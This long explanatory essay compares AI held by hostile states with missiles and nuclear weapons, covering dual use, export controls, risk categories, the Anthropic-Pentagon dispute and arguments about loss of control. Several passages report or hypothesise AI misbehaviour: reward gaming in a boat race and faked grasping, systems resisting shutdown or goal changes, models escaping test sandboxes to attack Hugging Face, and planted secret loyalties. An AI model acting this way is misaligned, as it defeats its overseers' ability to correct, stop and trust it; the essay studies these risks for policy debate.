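# AI in the Hands of Hostile States, Compared with Missiles and Nuclear Weapons

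## Dual use, hostile states and the two questions about AI's danger

Artificial intelligence (AI) refers to computer systems that do tasks for which people need intelligence, such as translating a text, recognising a face or writing a program. The most capable systems are now general-purpose, so one model can summarise a document, write code and operate other software for a user. Almost a billion people use such systems in daily life, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts.

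Many politicians, strategists and technology executives compare AI with a long-range missile or a nuclear weapon, and say its danger depends mainly on who holds it. Others reply that a sufficiently capable AI system would be dangerous whoever built it, or that the rush to build it before an adversary does is itself the hazard. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age, and found the analogy prominent among policymakers as well as academics.

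### Dual use

A dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers export controls, which are legal restrictions on selling or transferring listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Its definition of dual use, in *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (the Export Administration Regulations), also covers uses in terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) defines the term more broadly, as any technology that serves both beneficial and harmful ends. The broader definition suits AI better because much of the harm people do with it, such as fraud, isn't military.

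Enriched uranium is the classic example of dual use. Natural uranium contains very little of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction, so engineers raise its share, usually in centrifuges. Modest enrichment yields fuel for power stations, and further enrichment in the same kind of machine yields material for a bomb. Export law therefore covers the equipment too. *Identifying Items Controlled by EAR*, a compliance guide from the American university RPI, lists enrichment equipment and reactor parts among the controlled items.

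Rockets are also dual-use. A rocket that lifts a satellite into orbit can become a long-range missile if the satellite is replaced with a warhead and a re-entry vehicle. The American control list has ten categories, which the University of South Alabama's *Examples of dual-use items* sets out. One covers propulsion systems and space vehicles, and another covers computers.

AI coding models, which write and check programs, are the newest of these examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that systems that write working code also help people create malware. Finding a flaw in a program is the first step towards either repairing it or breaking in. The report cites a competition in which an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools and little human direction) identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

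An inspector could tell bomb-grade uranium from reactor fuel by measuring it, and a warhead from a satellite by looking at it. Inspecting a coding model would not show whether it is being used to secure systems or break into them, because a security engineer and an intruder can use the same model on different targets and for different purposes.

### What makes a state hostile

Export rules also depend on the buyer, because the goods alone do not determine whether a sale is safe. Exporters in the European Union need authorisation for everything on a common list of dual-use items. *Dual use export controls*, a summary on the Union's legal database, EUR-Lex, describes general authorisations that ease some exports to ten countries, including Japan, Switzerland and the United States. Such authorisations also covered Russia until 2022, when the Union removed it, citing the attack on Ukraine. The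 Union's relation with Russia had changed, though the sensors and machine tools on the list were no more dangerous than before. The rules on Iran have changed more than once, and a regulation on EUR-Lex records the Council's decision to re-impose a ban on supplying dual-use goods for use there.

A hostile state is one that the speaker's government treats as an adversary, so which states count as hostile depends on who is speaking. In September 2017 the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, said of AI that "whoever becomes the leader in this sphere will become the ruler of the world". An American planner would read this as a warning about Russia, while a Russian planner would read it as a reason not to leave the lead to the Americans. A nuclear example with larger consequences is the Baruch Plan, in which the United States proposed after the Second World War to hand dangerous nuclear activities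 to an international organisation. The Soviet Union refused, and one of the studies that Hatz reviewed attributes the refusal to a perception that the plan would cement American dominance.

Some governments may well be less trustworthy than others, and more willing to attack hospitals, spy on dissidents or break treaties. But showing this requires evidence of how they behave. Calling a state "hostile" is not evidence, because officials in any country can apply that label to another.

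### Why a general-purpose technology is a harder case than a weapon

A general-purpose technology is one that people use across the whole economy and not for one task. Electricity is the standard example. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *Engines of Power*, take three marks of such a technology from economic history:

- It has great scope for continual improvement.
- It is pervasive, which means both that many industries use it and that they use it for many different things. A screw passes only half of this test: nearly every workshop has screws, and they all fasten things together.
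- It has strong complementarities with other technologies, so most of the benefit arrives only when people redesign what surrounds it. Factory owners who merely swapped a steam engine for an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came after they rebuilt their plants so that each machine had its own motor.

Ding and Dafoe observe that every general-purpose technology is dual-use, but not every dual-use technology is general-purpose. Aircraft serve both airlines and air forces and have improved for a century, yet an aircraft engine has a narrow range of uses, and nuclear weapons have an even narrower one.

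In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, Horowitz (2018) groups AI with electricity and the internal combustion engine. He calls it an enabler, broader than a missile, a submarine or a tank. A munition is designed to damage a target, whereas image recognition quickly identifies and labels images, whether they are holiday photographs or the drone video that the US military wanted to analyse through Project Maven.

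AI is harder to keep from an adversary than missiles are. Restricting a general-purpose technology burdens a country's own farms, banks and hospitals, while restricting a missile part inconveniences only a few firms. Much AI development happens in private companies and universities, and Horowitz noted that some of these refuse to work with the military at all. Software also spreads easily. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* compares AI to cryptography, the science of secret codes, because both consist of algorithms that run on ordinary hardware and have many legitimate uses. Governments have struggled to control cryptography through export rules. The chips that run AI are a partial exception because they are physical objects, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for American policy, gives them the strategic importance that uranium had in the nuclear era.

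Dangerous AI models are also hard to define in law. Laws often define a weapon by its mechanism, as when a firearm is anything that expels a projectile by means of an explosive, but no such test identifies a dangerous AI model. *The LLM Mirage* (2026), a paper on weapons controls, argues that neither a model's architecture nor the computing power used to train it makes it a weapon, though people can make it one by developing, modifying or deploying it for military effect. By that argument, regulators should look at uses and effects, but a use becomes visible only late, often after the model is beyond their reach.

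"Holding" AI is also harder to define than holding missiles, which can be counted. A country's hold on electricity in 1910, for comparison, consisted of power stations, engineers and factories. Ding and Dafoe argue that armed forces benefit most from a general-purpose technology when they can draw on a strong civilian industry. Russia pioneered electronic countermeasures in combat in 1904 but could not build on that lead because its electrical industry was weak. The industry's output per head did not reach Britain's 1910 level until 1930.

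This affects how much a hostile state gains by copying or stealing a model. Horowitz thought that commercially driven AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between armed forces, but that the opposite could happen if military uses needed specialised research or very costly computing. Ding and Dafoe expect laggards to stay behind for longer. Both works predate ChatGPT, and Horowitz considered only narrow AI, meaning systems that do one task. A stolen general-purpose model may be of more immediate use than a stolen dynamo was, because someone who wants only to break into computer networks can start before the wider economy has adapted to AI.

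### Who controls AI, and whether anyone can

The question so far has been who controls AI, which assumes that somebody does. In May 2014, the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell raised a second question in an opinion piece for The Independent, prompted by the film *Transcendence*. They wrote that the short-term impact of AI "depends on who controls it", but the long-term impact "depends on whether it can be controlled at all".

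Their near-term examples included autonomous weapons that select their own targets. In the long term, they imagined machines that repeatedly improve their own design until they beat financial markets, out-invent human researchers and develop weapons that people cannot understand.

The question of who controls AI matters only if somebody does control it. If control failed altogether, the nationality of the laboratory would matter mainly as a clue to how careful its staff had been. If engineers found a way to keep even very capable systems obedient, it would matter more than ever who gave the orders, because the system would carry out a tyrant's instructions as faithfully as anyone else's. The 2014 piece puts the two questions in sequence, short term and then long term, but that order is a forecast, not a logical necessity. A government could face a hostile state armed with AI and an AI system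 outside its own control in the same month.

"Hostile" also means different things in the two questions. A hostile state pursues its aims at another state's expense, but few serious writers expect a machine to hate anyone. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a paper for policymakers, Eden (2016) found that nearly all careful accounts attribute the danger to indifference, with a very capable system pursuing a goal in which human welfare plays no part, and reject the robot uprising seen in films. He listed whether AI can be controlled as the first open question.

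### Misuse, accidents and structural risk

A widely used classification divides AI risks by cause into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) described this division in *Thinking About Risks From AI* and argued that it is incomplete.

Misuse is harm that people cause by using AI as they intend to. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of a deepfake, a realistic but synthetic picture, video or recording, made to disrupt an election or trick a victim into giving up a password. Fear of AI in the hands of hostile states is mostly a fear of misuse.

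An accident is harm caused by a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. The usual example is a self-driving car that misreads its surroundings and crashes.

Structural risk arises when a technology changes people's circumstances so that sensible and well-meaning people make dangerous choices. Nuclear deterrence prevents an attack by credibly threatening unacceptable costs, so it depends on each side being able to strike back after a first blow. If AI made it much easier to track an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, each side might fear losing that ability and feel pressure to escalate early in a crisis. A nuclear war could follow even if no AI system malfunctioned and nobody misused one. Zwetsloot and Dafoe did not claim to know how plausible this is.

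A government tries to prevent misuse by changing the malicious person's motives or limiting his access to the technology, and to prevent accidents by making engineers more careful and systems sturdier. But when the risk is structural, replacing any one person leaves it about the same.

Real events do not fit neatly into these categories. When one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a person in early 2018, commentators first blamed its vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. They feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive. So the accident had a structural cause. It also looks a good deal like negligence, and critics of the classification object most strongly to how it handles negligence. In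 the online debate under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one reader took the complaint to be that a catastrophe nobody intended, but somebody carelessly allowed, is neither an accident nor misuse. The AI researcher Rohin Shah answered that people call the failures of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents and still blame Boeing. His usage seems more workable, as long as calling something an accident never comes to imply that nobody was at fault.

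Loss of control is an extreme kind of accident in which an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it and nobody can readily stop it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it more narrowly, as cases where systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. According to the report, the system must be capable of undermining human control, have a propensity to do so, and be deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. A customer-service chatbot has far less opportunity than a system with access to cloud computing, where it might copy itself. Experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is, and some consider such scenarios implausible.

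The same writers judged, from evidence published before December 2025, that systems then in use lacked the necessary capabilities. That judgement soon became dated. By August 2026, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* had cited new research on control-undermining behaviour and on agents with high autonomy in cyber operations. It also recommended continuous monitoring of systems such as Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic.

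The Singapore document also notes that loss of control can be intentional, because people might deliberately release a highly autonomous system. Such a release would start as misuse and leave the releaser unable to call the system back. A hostile state, or a reckless friendly one, could therefore cause loss of control without any engineer making a mistake.

### Three positions

People who disagree about AI and hostile states mostly start from one of three convictions. Some think who holds AI matters most, because it is a powerful tool and the worst outcome is an adversary getting it first, or at all. Others think the machine itself matters most, because a sufficiently capable autonomous system would be dangerous in anyone's hands, including a decent government's. Still others think the race matters most, because fear of falling behind drives every side to take risks it would otherwise refuse.

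Many people hold more than one of these worries. Hawking and his co-authors worried about the holder in the near term and the machine later on, and they also described the field as an arms race. *Superintelligence Strategy* combines keeping chips from rogue actors with threatening to sabotage any state's destabilising AI project. The worries are compatible, and one can make another worse, as when competition tempts a developer to skimp on the safeguards that keep a system under control. But they can lead to conflicting remedies. A government that fears the holder above all has reason to build faster than its adversary, which is exactly what someone who fears the machine or the race considers dangerous.

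## The case that the danger lies in who controls AI

In 2017, Putin told a group of students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. Horowitz, in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, credits him with bringing AI out of the laboratories and "to the forefront of international politics". Meyer (2017), in *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World*, reported that Putin also thought it "strongly undesirable if someone wins a monopolist position" and promised that Russia would share its know-how with everyone, as it does its nuclear technology. Associated Press' *Putin* (2017) has the same passage in a slightly different translation. Russia was well behind the United States and China, so Putin had an interest in opposing a monopoly.

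Later speakers mostly kept the prediction and dropped the objection to monopoly. In June 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) described one of the few beliefs that Donald Trump and Joe Biden shared, that America must keep its lead in AI or risk a world dominated by communist China. RedState's *Trump* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" in September 2026.

### The argument step by step

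Speakers rarely spell the argument out. In full it has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI has no aims of its own. It does what the people who run it set it to do.
2. AI greatly increases the power of whoever holds it.
3. Some states would use that power to conquer other countries or to repress their own people.
4. So the outcome depends on who leads in AI.

Some people who hold this view think that a machine takeover is fiction, and they need all three premises. Others think a takeover is possible but that a hostile state leading in AI is the more urgent danger. They don't need the claim that AI has no aims, but they have to explain why the danger from a hostile state should come before that of a takeover.

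### Whether AI has aims of its own

The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued bluntly in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that AI has no aims. He described it as a computer program like any other, which people own and control. He called the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a "profound category error", because AI did not evolve through a struggle for survival as animals did, and said it would not come alive "any more than your toaster will".

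Yann LeCun, one of the founders of modern machine learning, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made a more careful case in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019. They argue that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate because the two went together in human evolution. Intelligence helped our primate ancestors rise within the group and have more offspring. But it is only one useful adaptation among many, like claws or flight, and the article holds that it does not produce a drive for domination "any more than horns do".

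LeCun also says that chimpanzees, baboons and wolves live in hierarchies and some of them want to lead, while orangutans, which are clever but not social, show no such drive. He adds that politicians and business leaders often employ people smarter than themselves, who still take instructions. *Fear our new robot overlords* (2016) quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who agrees that goals are "extraneous to the intelligence itself".

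These arguments work well against the idea that AI would want to dominate others as apes do. They apply less to what a very capable system might do in pursuit of a goal that a person gave it. AI agents are built to pursue goals, so Andreessen's statement that AI "doesn't have goals" fits the chatbots of 2023 better than the products of 2026. The comparison with clever staff is also weak, because employees depend on a salary, fear the law and usually could not run the country if they tried. None of this is necessarily true of software.

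Owning an AI does not guarantee control over it either. The critic Alan Jacobs pointed out, in notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, that chatbots had generated fake court rulings and emphatic claims that the rulings were real, though nobody had designed them to do so.

In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also treat AI as a tool, but they argue from how economies and institutions work more than from the nature of minds. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They reject the idea that AI is like a new species. Their key distinction is between capability, which is what a system can do, and power, which is its ability to change the world around it. People decide how much power to give a system. Engineers can restrict its permissions, monitor it and build in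 automatic cut-offs, much as they do with other hazardous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect that poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be commercially worthwhile.

In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take misuse seriously but would put most of the defences outside the model. A model that drafts a persuasive e-mail cannot reliably tell whether the user will send it to customers or to the victims of a fraud. They would therefore rely more on filters on the recipient's side than on teaching the model to refuse.

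Narayanan and Kapoor do not endorse a race with China. They think knowledge of how to build models spreads across borders quickly, while fitting AI into an economy takes decades, so a few months' lead in building models matters less than the ability to put them to use. They also oppose restricting powerful models to a few hands, because a society that relies on this restriction has no protection when it fails.

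LeCun is also an awkward person for supporters of the AI race to cite. ThePrint's *Why 'Godfather of AI' Yann LeCun isn't worried about LLMs developing superintelligence* (2026) reports his view that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. He also said that even the best of them cannot match a cat. If he is right, they might still be valuable to a spy agency, but they would be unlikely to let anyone rule the world.

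### How AI adds to its holder's power

Most claims about the power AI would bring begin with war. Putin told the students that countries would fight future wars with drones and the side with the better drones would win. The investor Mark Cuban said in 2024 that "Whoever wins AI has the best military" (Ma, 2024, in Fortune). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, told his podcast audience that the armies of the future would consist of drones and robots, according to Axios. All three made predictions without giving much evidence.

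A stronger reason to accept the premise is that AI can replace people whom a ruler would otherwise have to recruit, pay and trust. A secret police force that tapped a million telephones would once have needed people to listen to the calls. Software can now transcribe and summarise the calls and pick out names, so a small staff could watch a large population. AI can also replace the scarce, highly skilled people once needed to break into computer networks.

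Better advice is another source of power. Andreessen expected that commanders and political leaders would have AI advisers, and that their better decisions would reduce deaths in war. Jacobs replied that countries at war often want to kill a lot of people and would use the advice for that. His objection supports the case that the danger lies in who controls AI, because it makes the result depend on what the leader wants.

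How quickly AI gives a state power depends on how the state uses it. An army needs a strong civilian industry behind it, as Ding and Dafoe argued, but surveillance and hacking need far less industrial support. The premise is therefore better supported for repression and espionage than for conquest, at least in the next few years.

### What a hostile state would do with it

Andreessen wrote that the Chinese Communist Party sees AI as "a mechanism for authoritarian population control, full stop". He expected the Party to spread this approach abroad through 5G telephone networks, development loans and consumer apps such as TikTok. According to Fortune (2023), he said that Chinese suppliers tell a president or prime minister that their equipment will give him better control of his population, and that many rulers find this attractive.

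The evidence of repression is solid. China has some of the world's leading makers of surveillance cameras, and its government has used the cameras against its own citizens. But this doesn't show that repression is China's only aim for AI, as Andreessen's "full stop" implies. The Chinese government's 2017 plan for AI, which his essay links to, is largely about industry and economic growth.

A government that spies on its own people does not necessarily plan to invade anyone, so the claim that hostile states seek conquest needs separate evidence. Russia's invasion of Ukraine is good evidence that at least one state hostile to the West will use force to take territory. For China, the question is mostly about Taiwan and the surrounding seas, and experts disagree about it. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has warned of dangers that fall between domestic spying and invasion.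 According to Ma (2024), in *Sam Altman issues call to arms*, he said that authoritarian governments with a lead in AI would force foreign companies to share user data and would build new cyberweapons.

Chinese officials use the same argument. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote that foreign powers could use AI to threaten social order in China. He called AI the "main battleground for global technological competition", according to RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster'* (2026), and cited the hacking abilities of two American systems, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and one from OpenAI. Chen's complaint does not make the two governments equally trustworthy, but an American who makes this argument to a neutral country needs evidence of how each government behaves, because Chen can make the same argument.

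### How much a lead decides

The argument that everything depends on who leads holds only if the lead is large and lasting enough to matter. Estimates in January 2026 suggested that the American lead over China was short. PolitiFact cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, who thought a Chinese company would match the best new American model within about six to 18 months. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, put the gap at six months. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had said that China was "nanoseconds" behind, though he also wanted to sell chips there.

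With a six-month lead, the United States would get each new capability six months before its rival. Those months could matter a great deal in a crisis, or if the United States used them to repair its own software before an enemy could attack it. But a temporary advantage is much less than the final victory implied by "whoever wins AI, wins".

An AI race could have a finishing line if AI speeds up its own improvement. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in a January 2025 essay on export controls that if AI systems help to build better AI systems, a country with a temporary lead might turn it into a lasting one. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the entrepreneur Elon Musk had earlier worried about a more extreme version, in which progress becomes so fast that competitors are left far behind. Meyer saw that this would give enormous power to whoever built the leading system, or to the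 system itself.

That last possibility is a serious problem for anyone who thinks AI takeover is fiction. If AI improves itself faster, a small lead is worth more, but people have less time to check what the new systems will do. If progress is slow enough for people to stay comfortably in charge, a rival probably has time to catch up.

Andreessen seems to define winning as having most of the world, eventually including China, run on American and Western products. This is a coherent aim, and it resembles the contest over telephone networks more than a contest over missiles. But he also wrote that AI is "like air" and will be everywhere, because it consists of mathematics and code and anyone can learn to build it from free courses. His view implies that no country can keep AI from another, and that hostile states will have capable AI whoever wins.

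### The version that treats takeover as fiction

Trump made the most prominent statement of this version on 14 September 2026. Two days earlier, Amodei had called on AI companies to slow down, and Altman and Musk had echoed him. Trump responded with six posts on his platform, Truth Social. According to RTL Today, he called himself "the Hoax Buster" and compared fears of AI with warnings about climate change. The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda* quotes him calling "AI taking over the World, destroying Humanity" a "HOAX".

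Trump also warned in the posts of a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, according to RedState, and said that only China was happy about it. He wrote that the United States was leading and would continue to. He said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies. *'I am the Hoax Buster'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Vice-President JD Vance and House Speaker Mike Johnson backed him.

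Trump mainly questioned the executives' motives, asking when the leaders of any industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. Andreessen had been suspicious of executives in 2023 for the opposite reason, that they would profit from regulation. He divided its supporters into "Baptists", who sincerely believe that AI is dangerous, and "Bootleggers", executives who expect to get richer because regulation will keep smaller competitors out. The terms come from the campaign to ban alcohol in America.

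Neither account of their motives shows whether engineers can keep control of a very capable system. The power to regulate a company also doesn't help much if the company doesn't know how to control what it has built. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue what people intend, wrote five days before the posts that the company had no plan yet for doing this with superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. That is one researcher's guess, but RedState, which is sympathetic to Trump, reported it together with the posts.

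The people who question others' motives also have financial interests in AI policy. The New Republic points out that Trump's financial disclosures for 2026 show millions of dollars in purchases of technology shares, including Nvidia and Microsoft. Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups. Both men may still be right, but they have as much to gain from the opposite policy as any Bootlegger has from the policy he supports.

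Andreessen gave a fuller argument than Trump. His essay dismissed four of five fears about AI, including mass unemployment and takeover, but accepted the fifth, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. His remedies were existing criminal law and the use of AI for defence. He wrote that the "single greatest risk" was that China, and not the West, would achieve global dominance in AI. He proposed the strategy "We win, they lose", taken from Ronald Reagan's policy towards the Soviet Union. He argued that companies should build AI as fast as they can and that nobody should restrict open-source AI, which anyone may download and use.

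Criminal law is a weak remedy here because American courts can seldom try a hacker who works for a foreign government in that government's territory. The remaining option is defence, which may be enough for many threats. Unrestricted open-source AI would also be available to the Chinese police and army on the day of its release. Andreessen accepts this because he thinks preventing it would require a world government that monitors every computer. His position is consistent, though it may exaggerate what control would take.

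He also complained that people who fear a takeover offer no testable hypothesis and cannot say when the danger would begin. That complaint was reasonable in 2023, but OpenAI has since reported an incident that can be investigated, in which experimental models escaped from their secure testing spaces and attacked Hugging Face, a site that stores code.

### The version that takes both dangers seriously

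Altman's July 2024 opinion piece in the Washington Post is an early statement of the combined version, though it focuses much more on authoritarian control than on the other danger. He called the control of AI the "urgent question of our time" and described two possible futures. Either the United States and its allies spread the technology's benefits, or authoritarian governments use it to "cement and expand their power". He wrote that there was "no third option" and quoted Putin's prediction.

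According to Ma, Altman wanted a coalition led by the United States to do four things:

- protect its AI with better security;
- build many more data centres and power plants;
- set clear rules for export controls and foreign investment;
- help to establish international norms for developing and using AI.

On the last of these, Altman wrote that safety-focused norms would require a continuing dialogue with China. He suggested several models for an international body, including the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. He wrote almost nothing directly in the piece about loss of control, although an AI system outside anyone's control would be a third option. He had taken that danger seriously elsewhere. In 2023 he signed a short public statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.

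Amodei's essays develop the combined version. *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies should gain a clear advantage in powerful AI by building quickly and denying its adversaries advanced chips. The coalition would then offer to share the benefits with countries that joined, until holding out made little sense. *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) treated AI systems that act against human wishes as one danger and the use of AI to seize or keep power as another. Bloomberg's *Tech Chiefs at Davos Highlight AI's Power as a Geopolitical Tool* (2026) reported that Amodei also compared AI chips to nuclear weapons that month.

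One argument for putting the hostile state first is that everyone agrees some authoritarian governments already use AI for repression, whereas experts disagree about whether an AI takeover is even possible. Another is that a government with perfect surveillance might be impossible to overthrow, so waiting to see could be a mistake that nobody can correct. Ben Buchanan, a former White House adviser on AI, has also argued that a country with a comfortable lead can use some of it to work on safety.

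This version is harder to refute than Trump's, because evidence that machines can escape control does not count against it. It depends on a judgement about which danger is larger and which will come first, and that judgement can change. By September 2026 Amodei, who had wanted democracies to scale up quickly, was asking companies to slow down. He still worried about dictators, but his recommendations now gave more weight to the danger of machines escaping control.

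Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026), a post by a researcher with ties to OpenAI and Harvard, also criticizes this remedy. It objects to concentrating AI now in the hope of spreading its benefits later, and compares this to bloody revolutions, which often end in authoritarian regimes. A coalition that built an overwhelming lead would have to give up some of its power afterwards, and it is hard to see who could make it do so.

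### Holders at home

Anyone who thinks the danger lies in who controls AI also has to consider who controls it in their own country. AI that would help a foreign dictator monitor the public would also help an American president, a British intelligence agency or the head of an AI company do so.

People who seize power have always needed soldiers willing to fire and officials willing to carry out orders, and coups have failed because enough of them refused. If AI systems did this work, a leader would need far fewer willing people. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by researchers at the British institute Forethought, describes three ways this could happen. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only him. Someone inside a company could build a secret loyalty into a model that the army and the civil service later adopt. Or a small group could keep the best systems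 for strategy, persuasion and hacking to itself. No coup has yet happened in any of these ways.

Amodei accepts much of this. In *The Adolescence of Technology* he put the Chinese Communist Party at the top of his list of those who might use AI to seize power, but he also included democratic governments and AI companies, an unusual admission for the head of an AI company. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence* goes further, complaining that OpenAI and Anthropic talk about democracy but never asked the public whether it wanted their chatbots. The complaint has some force against a company that says its product might decide who rules the world, even though few companies hold a vote before they sell a product.

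Trump's answer to the problem was that a strong and smart president is the only guardrail AI needs. Windows on Theory had rejected this kind of answer two months earlier, arguing that the United States thrived for 250 years "not because our presidents have all been saints or geniuses", but because of checks and balances. It therefore asks developers to build a wide distribution of power into AI from the start. Trump's answer is also risky for his own supporters, because his successor will inherit the powers he claims. RedState closed its report by asking what would happen if a Democratic administration took office.

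### The dispute between Anthropic and the defence department

This became a practical question in early 2026, when the US defence department, which was using Anthropic's model Claude, wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of people in the United States and weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement.

Amodei explained the refusal in a public statement in February. On surveillance, he argued that AI can assemble scattered records, each harmless by itself, into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He said the law had not adapted to this, because agencies can buy much of the data without a warrant. He objected more narrowly to fully autonomous weapons, accepting that they might one day be necessary for defence but arguing that existing models were not reliable enough.

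The department's officials replied that they had no interest in illegal surveillance, and that existing law and military policy already covered both subjects. They mainly objected to the idea that a supplier could set limits on military operations. Voters elect a president, who appoints the defence secretary, and Congress oversees them both, but nobody elected Amodei. The officials also feared that an operation might stall during a dispute with a software company over its terms of use.

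Anthropic lost the department's business. RedState reported that the Pentagon barred the company from government use, and Anthropic challenged the government in court, where early rulings were mixed. In May, Bloomberg's *Top Trump Aide Says Administration Won't Pick Winners in AI Race* (2026) still described a feud between the administration and the company.

Both sides were arguing about who should control AI, and each had a point. The department was right that a private company is a poor substitute for a legislature. A firm's terms of use can change with its owners or finances, and another supplier may accept what the first refused. But limiting AI to "any lawful purpose" protects people only as much as the law does. If the law permits an agency to buy the location records of millions of people and analyze them with an AI model, a promise to obey the law does not prevent mass surveillance.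 Congress could settle that part of the dispute by changing the law.

### Elections and courts

People who want democracies to lead in AI have a good reply to the charge of inconsistency. They can say that elections, courts, a free press and rival parties restrain some holders of AI more than others, so abuses are more likely to come to light and voters can remove the people responsible. This reply doesn't depend on American or European leaders being better people than Chinese or Russian ones.

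The Anthropic dispute gives this reply some support. A company refused a demand from the world's most powerful military, published its reasons and sued the government. It is hard to imagine a Chinese company doing the same, because China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work. But Anthropic lost government business by refusing, which may discourage its competitors from refusing similar demands.

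Restraints of this kind work slowly compared with the pace of change in AI. Courts can rule only on cases brought before them, and it is difficult to bring a case about a secret programme. In September 2026, RTL Today described Congress as apparently deadlocked on AI. Forethought's researchers would add that some of the oldest restraints are informal, such as an official resigning or talking to a journalist, and that AI could remove these without any change in the law.

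The reply also changes which policy follows from the argument. If democracies deserve to lead because their institutions restrain their governments, then weakening those institutions to win the race removes the reason for wanting democracies to win. A government that took the argument seriously would strengthen oversight of its own use of AI while it tried to stay ahead.

Elections also mainly protect the people who can vote in them. In June 2026, according to RedState, the Trump administration blocked foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models on national-security grounds. Unlike American voters, the foreign customers who lost access could not punish the administration at the polls.

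## The case that autonomous AI would be dangerous in anyone's hands

Elections and courts can restrain people who use AI badly. They would be much less useful against an AI system that its own operators could no longer direct, and some researchers expect operators to lose control of very capable systems no matter who builds them.

Proponents of this argument say that engineers train modern AI systems instead of programming them, so nobody directly chooses what a system aims at. Almost any aim, they argue, gives a system reasons to gather resources and keep running. A system more capable than the people in charge of it could act on those reasons and defeat attempts to stop it, in which case the builder's good intentions would not protect anyone, including the builder.

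### Trained, not programmed

Engineers build a large AI model by starting with billions of adjustable numbers, giving the model tasks, scoring its answers and letting an automatic procedure adjust the numbers to raise the scores. They don't decide every rule in it, as the writer of a payroll program does. The finished model may do the tasks very well, but it contains no written statement of purpose for an inspector to read. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that Anthropic still understood only a tiny fraction of what happens inside its models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026).

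The score is also only a stand-in for what the engineers want. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives the example of a boat-racing game in which an AI system earned points for hitting green blocks along the course. It learned to steer in circles and keep hitting the same blocks. Another system, trained to grasp objects using people's ratings of its attempts, learned to position its hand so that it only appeared to grasp them. Carlsmith, a philosopher, concedes that such faults are generally easy to fix in weak systems, but he thinks they get harder to fix as systems improve. Customers value an AI that finds unexpected solutions, and engineers can't check in advance for tricks they haven't imagined.

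### Why different aims lead to the same behaviour

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", his word for tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". For instance, a system that pursues a goal would try to improve itself, because a better system reaches its goal more often. Nick Bostrom developed this idea, now called instrumental convergence, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. It holds that systems with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same intermediate goals, which are to stay in operation, keep their final goals unchanged, become more capable, develop technology and acquire resources.

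Suppose a company puts an AI system in charge of an electricity grid and tells it to cut costs. It can't cut costs once an engineer has switched it off, so a plan that keeps it running scores better than one that doesn't. Stuart Russell makes the same point about a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't fetch it if it's "dead". If an engineer rewrote the system's goal, it would no longer cut costs, so a good plan prevents that too. More computing power would also help it forecast demand. These incentives all come from the goal of cutting costs and don't require a fear of death or hostility towards engineers.

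Researchers at OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight and the seekers only for seeing them, and neither team earned any for touching the objects. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with blocks. The seekers then learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Carlsmith counts this as a rudimentary case of acquiring resources. He adds that the setting was very simple and that the researchers were not trying to discourage the behaviour.

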